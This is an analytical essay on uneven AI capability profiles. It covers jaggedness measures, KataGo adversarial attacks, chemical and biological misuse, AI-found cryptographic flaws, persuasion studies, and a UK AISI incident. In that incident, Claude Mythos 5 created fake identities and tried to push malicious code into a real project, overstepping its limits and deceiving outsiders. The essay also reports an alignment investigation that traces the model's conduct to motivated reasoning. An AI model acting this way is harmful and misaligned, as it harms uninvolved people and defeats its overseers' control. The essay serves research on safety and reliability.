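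*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the Google DeepMind framework, keeps its ten scores separate. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework has three stages:

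1. Evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that models can't have seen the answers, and an independent body checks the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

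This is still a proposal, illustrated in the paper with profiles of hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Measuring a system by the percentage of people it outperforms also has a drawback for studying savant systems, because it hides how far their strongest abilities exceed those of people. A system slightly better than everyone in the sample and one a thousand times better would both score 100%.

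Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, another Google DeepMind paper, propose a measure of the unevenness itself. For each task *i*, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The result, *z*ᵢ, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. To stop one extraordinary skill from swamping the rest, they cut off values above 3 or below −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the *N* results:

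*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²]

Here *z̄* is the model's average result. A model gets an index of zero if it is better than people by the same margin at everything, or worse by the same margin at everything. People's abilities are uneven too, and a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 in a mathematics competition, 1.99 standard deviations above the human expert average of 6.24. It solved 41% of a set of visual puzzles, 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. Its index was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages and had an index of 0.91, so it was both more capable and smoother.

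Two tests can't establish a trend, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. The example also shows how much the index depends on the tests. A model that made no mistakes on either would be 2.50 standard deviations above the experts in mathematics and 1.57 above the average person on the puzzles, so its index would be about 0.47. It would count as somewhat jagged only because people do better on the puzzles, which leaves less room to outscore them. The index also compares models with experts in mathematics but with people in general on the puzzles. If ordinary adults were the baseline for mathematics, both Gemini models would probably reach the cut-off of 3, which would raise their indices to about 2.0 and 1.3.

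Which tasks to include depends on who will use the profile. Morris and colleagues suggest cognitive abilities for researchers tracking progress towards AGI, practical skills such as writing or coding for people choosing a tool, and economically important uses for policymakers. But the lists of practical skills are unwieldy, and one European list has about 14,000 skills.

A model's performance can also be uneven within a single task. Haznitrama and colleagues, who found one factor that explained 75% of the variance in ordinary benchmarks, gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people had some trouble remembering their moves, averaging 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record. The models had the full record throughout, yet several had trouble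 using it and scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words.

The best models matched or exceeded people on text-only versions of all three tests. The models' overall scores on the psychologists' tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, but scores on one visual reasoning test were almost unrelated to that average (0.09). These figures come from ten models at most, but they suggest that a strong general factor can coexist with an ability it hardly predicts.

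### Perfect correlation between uneven models

Suppose three models take a mathematics test and a clock-reading test. People average 50 on both, with a standard deviation of 20.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading clocks | Mathematics, relative to people | Clocks, relative to people | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | +1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| B | 80 | 20 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 90 | 30 | +2 | −1 | 1.5 |

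The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, and a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model scores higher than people in mathematics and lower at reading clocks, and C's profile is exactly as uneven as A's.

A factor study would miss this because it compares each score with the models' average, which is 80 for mathematics and 20 for clocks, and not with the human average of 50. Adding one average person to the sample would lower the correlation from 1 to −0.54. Real tests can show the same pattern. Most adults find visual puzzles far easier than PhD-level science questions, but for many models it has been the other way round.

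So the factor studies support a limited version of the linear model, one that ranks language models but not people. Uneven profiles are consistent with a general factor, because all the models can share the same strengths and weaknesses. Developers train most of them on similar text by similar methods, so they are likely to share weaknesses.

### Mathematics, freelance work and facts in late 2026

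The strongest models of late 2026 are exceptionally good at mathematics. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. The next day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). An internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), the model found the core of the method with no human input.

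In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI's systems also settled the two big open problems in optimisation, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). No human mathematician has a comparable record over so short a time.

AI agents do less well on paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

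Factual reliability varies widely between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, rather than declines, on questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It had earlier reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

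Each rate is a share of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all the questions it was asked. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At a rate of 59%, it would answer 236 of the other 400 wrongly and admit ignorance on 164. At 4%, it would give 16 wrong answers. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows, since one that always declined to answer would score 0%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the firm's overall index but guessed more often than not when it didn't know the answer, so a model with a high general score may still guess often. The wide range of rates suggests that developers can reduce frequent guessing.

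The results in mathematics and freelance work differ partly because of how they are scored. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, and the failures do little harm because mathematicians can ignore them. But a freelancer who satisfied 41% of clients would struggle to find work. The results also come from different systems, some of them unreleased, so they don't form a profile of any one model.

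The human baselines differ too. The Remote Labor Index compares the model with a professional in that kind of work. Schneider's definition of a savant system compares it with a normal person, who would presumably fail most of these projects, so 41% could even be a strength by that standard. The hallucination rates have no human figure for comparison, and people also guess. The freelance results therefore show that leading models are well below specialists at much paid work, but neither set of figures shows a deficit compared with ordinary adults. The clearest evidence of such deficits is in visual tasks and long-term memory, but it comes from models released in 2025, and newer models may have surpassed them.

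### Whether the gaps are closing

On several measures, weaknesses are shrinking quickly. The top score on the *Remote Labor Index* rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, from 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. The rise from 27% to 57% on Hendrycks's scale also reflects smaller deficits, since that scale gives no credit for exceeding the adult standard.

Two of the ten models in Haznitrama and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also resembled people in which versions of the tests were hard for them. Their agreement with people was about as close as that between one person and another. For the other eight models, some of them about as new, the agreement was near zero or negative. Where it was negative, the model tended to do relatively well where people struggled and badly where people excelled. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, the two strongest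 models were outwardly more familiar, at least on these tests.

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes a study of thousands of real work tasks, in which AI abilities mostly rose smoothly instead of jumping from almost no success to almost complete success. Smooth progress doesn't by itself make a profile more even. Models A, B and C, for example, improve steadily on both tests, but their jaggedness never changes. Progress also isn't always smooth. The same item, from April 2026, mentions AI failing at more than 95% of freelance projects, but by November the best model's failure rate was below 60%.

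Meanwhile the peaks have become higher. Whether overall unevenness has fallen depends on how much weight a measure gives to performance far beyond the human range. Suppose a model moves from 2 to 10 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, and from 2 below to 1 above at reading clocks. Its jaggedness index falls from 2 to 1 with the cut-off at 3, but rises from 2 to 4.5 without it. The index with the cut-off suits someone who worries about unexpected failures, because the failures have gone, while the index without it suits someone who worries about what the mathematical ability makes possible.

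The index also can't show whether a system is still a savant. A system that scores 3 standard deviations above people on half of its tasks and level with them on the other half has an index of 1.5. A system that scores 1.5 above people on half and 1.5 below them on the rest has the same index, but only this second system has deficits. If a developer raised all of the second system's scores by 1.5, its profile would match the first's and its index would not change. To track a system's progress from savant to superintelligence, evaluators need to report its lowest scores as well as the spread.

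The evidence suggests that models' deficits are disappearing faster than their abilities are evening out. If that continues, the savant stage could end while their profiles are still very uneven, with models outperforming humans at almost everything but by widely different margins. The evidence is patchy, though, and nobody has published a full set of late-2026 profiles using one list of abilities and one human baseline.

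### What the samples and tests leave out

Nearly all the factor studies cover language models, and many of those models are closely related. Public leaderboards contain thousands of entries made by adjusting or merging a few base models. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and reduced them to 591 for this reason. Hardy and colleagues found that information about who submitted a model, and how well they documented it, accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. An analysis of 4,000 entries may therefore contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests. The leaderboards also consist mostly of open models, many of them small. The average model in Ilić and Gignac's main sample had about 15 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

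The choice of tests affects profiles at least as much. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, which would make models look more uneven than they are on everyday tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* deliberately includes tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it guarantees that any valleys will show up in the profile. The choice of tests can also hide strengths. Morris and colleagues warn that lists based on human psychology may overlook skills that people lack. For example, a list that left out reading a thousand pages in a minute would miss one of a chatbot's greatest strengths.

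Tools can change a profile, so it also matters whether they count as part of the system. For simplicity, Morris and colleagues compare a model on its own with people on their own. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole product, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use.

Specialised superhuman systems are almost entirely absent from this research. AlphaFold can't answer questions about history or law, and a chess engine has no score for competition mathematics. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may receive low scores on its index despite being very capable in their own domain. If researchers included such systems and gave them zeros on every test outside their speciality, the correlations would fall sharply, because a superb result on one test would no longer predict even a mediocre result on the others. Leaving them out is reasonable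 for comparing chatbots, but the strong general factor then describes only one family of AI systems and doesn't show whether high skill in general requires breadth.

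## Experiments and cases with systems superhuman at one task

Studies of language models reveal little about specialised superhuman systems, but researchers have examined one such system, KataGo, in unusual detail. KataGo is a free program, released in 2019, that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. Like AlphaZero, KataGo has little generality or autonomy, so it lacks most of the features that make people fear advanced AI, but it can still fail disastrously at Go.

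### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned Go by playing against itself, whereas the attacking programs played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could query KataGo's neural network for the move it would play in any position, but they couldn't see the numbers inside the network, and in a game they could only place stones or pass. Because an attacker would learn slowly if it lost every game, the researchers started each one against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

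One attacker won because KataGo passed too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the computer scoring rules still put the attacker ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and was trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

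Training a new attacker against the repaired program exposed a deeper weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, gradually surrounds the ring from outside, and captures it all at once. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, but this only partly protects it from the ring attacker. The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing repair.

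| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining ten million would take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost, returned to the last position in each from which it could have won, and let it examine a billion positions, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

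The attacker is bad at Go. In a month on a public server it played more than 2,300 games against human visitors and earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Its plan works only if the opponent ignores the danger to the ring, and people notice that danger easily.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice can beat the attacker. No ranking of these players from weakest to strongest could predict all three results. The linear model can therefore fail even within a single game, where there are no separate abilities to weigh against one another.

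People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked bot based on KataGo. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat practically any opponent. Other Go programs share the weakness. Without training against them, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs that even the best humans almost never beat.

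### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo with this defence and tried two more. For one, they trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attackers defeated all three defences.

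| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring around a tiny group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring, found by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
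| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones to set up the capture of one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. That rule rarely matters in ordinary games, so training has done little to teach KataGo when it does.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker's win rate against the arms-race defender fell from 81% to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions instead of 512. The defender also learned to beat attackers it had already faced, and across the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But it didn't learn a general defence. To a person, the different rings look much alike and are about equally easy to handle, while KataGo seems to need training on each variety. Tseng and colleagues suspect that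 self-play is the cause, because two copies of the same strong program rarely create such rings and so get little practice with them.

Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the ring attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. This is a large improvement, but these games are an easier test than an attacker trained specifically against the new network. KataGo's *Extra Networks* download page described training to fix blind spots as continuing through 2025.

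In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, lost one game to KataGo and then won two, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, a South Korean newspaper report. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese report on the second game, Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up part of the deficit in both.

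Shin won the second game with ordinary play, reducing the open space early and then protecting the lead. So the best human player needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo at normal Go, while an expert who knew the ring trick had beaten an older KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone advantage.

### Average performance and reliability

A system's average result depends on which situations it meets. Suppose a ring forms in one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo loses every such game. This lowers its overall win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, which no normal test would detect. But an opponent who knows about rings can try to create one in every game. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, an article from CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, says that a system can surpass top professionals in the common case and do worse than an amateur in certain situations.

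Even without tricks, "superhuman" may only mean winning most of the time. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, losing 26% and 36% of its games respectively. That is a fine record in a game where players can't see the whole map, but a failure rate that high would be unacceptable in a system that controls a power station.

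AlphaFold has blind spots, even though it has no opponent steering it towards them. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the site where a small molecule normally attaches to a protein, so that the molecule should no longer have fitted. AlphaFold 3 often placed it there anyway, which suggests that the program was partly relying on familiar examples rather than on physics. This may do no harm for a well-studied protein, but researchers looking for new drugs are more likely to be working on unusual cases, where such errors are more common and harder to spot.

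### From board games to other domains

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected reliability to be easier to achieve there. KataGo plays far above human level, an attacker has a limited set of moves, and the ring trick is simple enough to explain to a novice. In image recognition, training a system to resist deliberately altered pictures can make it worse at ordinary ones. Go has no such conflict in principle, because perfect play would also defeat every attack. They argue that if reliability is hard to achieve under these conditions, it will probably be harder in more open-ended settings.

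But Go also helps the attacker, who can practise in private against an exact copy of a program that never changes. A bank, by contrast, can keep its fraud detector secret, limit how often strangers query it, and update it when they find a weakness. Go programs may also be unusually fragile because nearly all of them learn by similar methods. Wang and colleagues suggest trying methods from poker that aim for play no opponent can exploit, or training against a varied population of opponents.

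Some evidence suggests that programs are fragile in other games too. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned small poker games and other simple games through self-play. When an attacker removed some of their options at crucial moments, this did far more damage than removing options at random. In one family of poker games, the attacker's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times to 4.8 times as the game became more complex. These games are tiny compared with Go, though, and a normal opponent can't remove a player's options.

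Results with language models are more hopeful. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attackers and defenders together and found that the defenders became steadily better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, even when the attacks were kept out of their training. But KataGo's defenders also did well until someone trained a new attacker against the finished system, so training a new attacker remains the more demanding test.

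The Go results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still be unreliable. They can't be used to estimate how often medical or financial AI fails. Anyone who claims that another system is reliable needs evidence beyond its average performance, preferably from people who have tried hard to make it fail.

### Misuse in chemistry and biology

A specialised system can also cause harm by working exactly as intended. A chess engine running on a phone lets a mediocre player cheat against a grandmaster. The player supplies the motive, enters the tournament and makes the moves, while the engine only calculates them. Cheating at chess does limited damage, but using a specialised system this way in chemistry or biology is much more dangerous.

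In 2022 Fabio Urbina, of the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and three colleagues described an experiment with a model that proposed possible medicines. The company normally used it to avoid toxic molecules, but this time the researchers had it search for them. In under six hours it listed about 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. The predictions may have been wrong, and producing any of the substances would still have required skill, equipment and restricted ingredients. But the model's lack of goals offered no protection, because its users could choose what it searched for.

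Biological design tools predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones. In September 2025 the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an assessment of 57 leading tools. They placed 13 in their highest category of concern, based on what the tools might make possible rather than on recorded attacks. Developers had released eight of the 13 fully openly, so people can obtain them without anyone checking who they are. Epoch AI had separately found that only 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards.

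Most of these tools help experts more than beginners, because a user has to know what to ask for, recognise a bad answer and carry out the laboratory work. A general language model might supply some of this knowledge. In a 2025 test of practical virology by the nonprofit SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% of questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

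Answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Manual skill seems to have been a bigger obstacle than missing information. But the trial used models from 2025, and today's are far more capable, so its results don't establish how much help a novice would get now. An agent that can run a design tool and interpret its output also removes a step that used to require an expert.

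### Proposals to build only specialised systems

Specialised systems are still less dangerous than a superintelligence might be. A program that only predicts protein structures can't deceive its operators, copy itself to another computer or plan to take power, however good its predictions are. Testers can also judge it by a clear standard in its domain, and people decide how to use its answers. Several proposals aim to get the benefits of superhuman AI from specialised systems.

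In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) asked how people could safely use AI that could already improve itself without limit. He suggested having it produce the most compact system that could still learn anything. Vocabulary, history and plans for the outside world take up space and aren't needed for learning, so a compact learner would lack them. Engineers could then teach each copy one subject, such as proving theorems or designing aircraft, and restore it to an earlier state after each task so that it did not accumulate other knowledge.

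Drexler saw that in some fields it is hard to tell what a system could infer from the facts it has been given, and that people could combine safe specialists into a risky system. Another problem is that his specialists begin as copies of a general learner, and someone less careful could teach that same learner everything.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that solve particular problems, tend to be domain-specific and have limited autonomy. He preferred this to building an unbounded superintelligence that people would have to control. Medicine was a leading example. Microsoft had reported that its diagnostic system solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for experienced doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference books.

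That system reached its best result by coordinating copies of o3, a general language model, so only Microsoft's use of it is specialised. Suleyman's other examples include an AI companion for everyone, which would need to discuss almost anything. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, likewise defines "tool AI" as a combination of general-purpose AI at about the human level, narrow AI and guaranteed control. The safety of such systems depends largely on that control, because the general model inside them is not limited to one task as a chess engine is.

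Even a narrow system can erode the skills of the people who are supposed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different groups of patients, so other changes may have contributed, but the result is worrying because the system relies on doctors to notice its mistakes.

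Relying on AI does not always have this effect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how human Go players improved by studying the unconventional moves of superhuman programs. Go players still have to choose their own moves in tournaments, so they have a reason to understand the program's ideas instead of just accepting its answer. Clinics could give doctors the same incentive by having them regularly work without the AI.

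The case that specialised systems are safe is weakest when people connect them to general agents. A chatbot that plays chess badly becomes superhuman at it as soon as it can run Stockfish. Similarly, an agent with access to a biological design tool gains the tool's skill and adds the planning and autonomy that the tool lacks. General models already program well enough for people to use them for hacking, so they can often operate such software without help. A specialised system's safety therefore depends partly on what else can use it, which its developer can't control after releasing it openly.

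## Observed harms from general models with uneven abilities

A general model can sometimes do something dangerous without a specialised tool, because it may have the skill itself. People who worry about savant systems fear that a dangerous skill will arrive while a model is still weak at other things, that very able models will show poor judgement, and that users will trust a model where it fails because it excels elsewhere. There is evidence for all three dangers, but a model with no weaknesses could do some of the same harm.

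### Breaking codes and finding flaws

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from its supposed sender. An international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and it was a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK that one researcher worked out with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reported that the model halved HAWK's effective key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

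Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Anthropic's published code recovers a secret key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a large server, though The Hacker News (2026) notes that this works only on HAWK-256, a smaller version of HAWK. Nobody was yet relying on HAWK to protect real systems, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

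The same project also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) cautions that the two results differ greatly in quality.

The model still needed help with things that come easily to a good researcher. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced some of the project's prompts on his blog (Willison (2026)). In one, a researcher complains that the models assume a problem is impossible and "need a good amount of prompting". In others, the researcher stops the model from switching targets and reminds it to look for something worth publishing. This is the partnership Sotos described, in which a person makes up for a savant system's deficits. Here the model did the mathematics with a person providing persistence and a sense of which problems matter.

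Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, came to light in October 2026. Security researchers reported them after auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models, and its developers rushed out repairs, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Within days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks.

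A superintelligence could presumably have found all these flaws too, so the skill would be dangerous even in a model without weaknesses. Unevenness affects how much warning people get. If all abilities rose together, a government could prepare for dangerous skills by watching a model's general level. Morris and colleagues warn that anyone who watches only the general level may miss a sudden jump in one skill, such as finding software flaws, until it threatens banks or power grids.

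They also think a model's weakest abilities are worth watching. Planning a biological attack or carrying out a complicated hack takes a combination of reasoning, programming and subject knowledge, so a model with only one of these is less useful to an attacker. Its existing strengths become more dangerous as its weakest abilities improve.

### Persuading people

A model can persuade people through conversation alone. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had 1,242 people take an online quiz while a persuader tried to steer their answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. People followed the model's suggestions 7.6 percentage points more often than the human persuaders'. This helped them when the model steered them towards the right answer and hurt them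 when it steered them towards a wrong one.

Political persuasion is a more realistic test. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that favoured one candidate. A chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one favouring Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. But participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and voters who could end the conversation might be harder to persuade.

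Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both had more effect than tailoring arguments to the individual. The models persuaded largely by making many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

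This finding fits one of Morris and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a model that is very good at persuasion but poor at factual accuracy. Such a model can mislead voters even if its operator only asked it to be convincing. The uneven profile causes part of the harm, because a persuasive model that was also accurate would mislead people only if someone wanted it to. However, making models more accurate wouldn't stop a dishonest campaign, which could instruct the model to lie.

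### Mythos 5 in a government test

Morris and colleagues use "Golem problem" to describe a system with superhuman skill in a narrow area but without the common sense to use it safely. An incident in July 2026 looks at first like an example.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that testers gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against people or organisations outside the exercise. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

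In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. A member of the public tested the code in isolation and found it was malicious, and the maintainer refused it. AISI has found no evidence that harm resulted, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

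Mistakes in the test contributed to Mythos 5's conduct. In some runs, the instructions prohibited the intended route to the solution, so the model could hardly complete the task within the rules. It tried the prohibited route in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). No one had told it not to use the internet against outsiders, either. AISI doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain the model's conduct, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

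### Ability or motivation

Mythos 5 might have attacked because it couldn't recognize that the maintainer was a real person, which would be a gap in ability. Or it might have been able to recognize this but had too strong a tendency to finish the task, which would be a gap in motivation. "Motivation" here means what a model tends to pursue, whether or not it has feelings about it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of these explanations carried out for AISI. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about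 the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked when it carried on with the task, including in every run with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section forbidding the attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

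These results are evidence against a simple gap in ability, which would have led Mythos 5 to give wrong answers however it was asked. Instead, it could give the right answer and then act against it.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. A model that was merely poor at weighing evidence should sometimes make bad arguments that the maintainer was real. Less capable Anthropic models used fewer of the 15 kinds of argument than Mythos 5 did. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, meaning that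 it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue, but they acknowledge that they lack information about its training that could confirm the cause.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis, attributing this incident and some of Anthropic's own to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It doesn't mention any missing skill.

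According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replayed the incident from early points in the run, and Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. So the model may often have failed to consider what it knew. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes monitoring one's own thinking in its scheme of cognitive faculties, so under that scheme this failure would partly be a weakness in ability.

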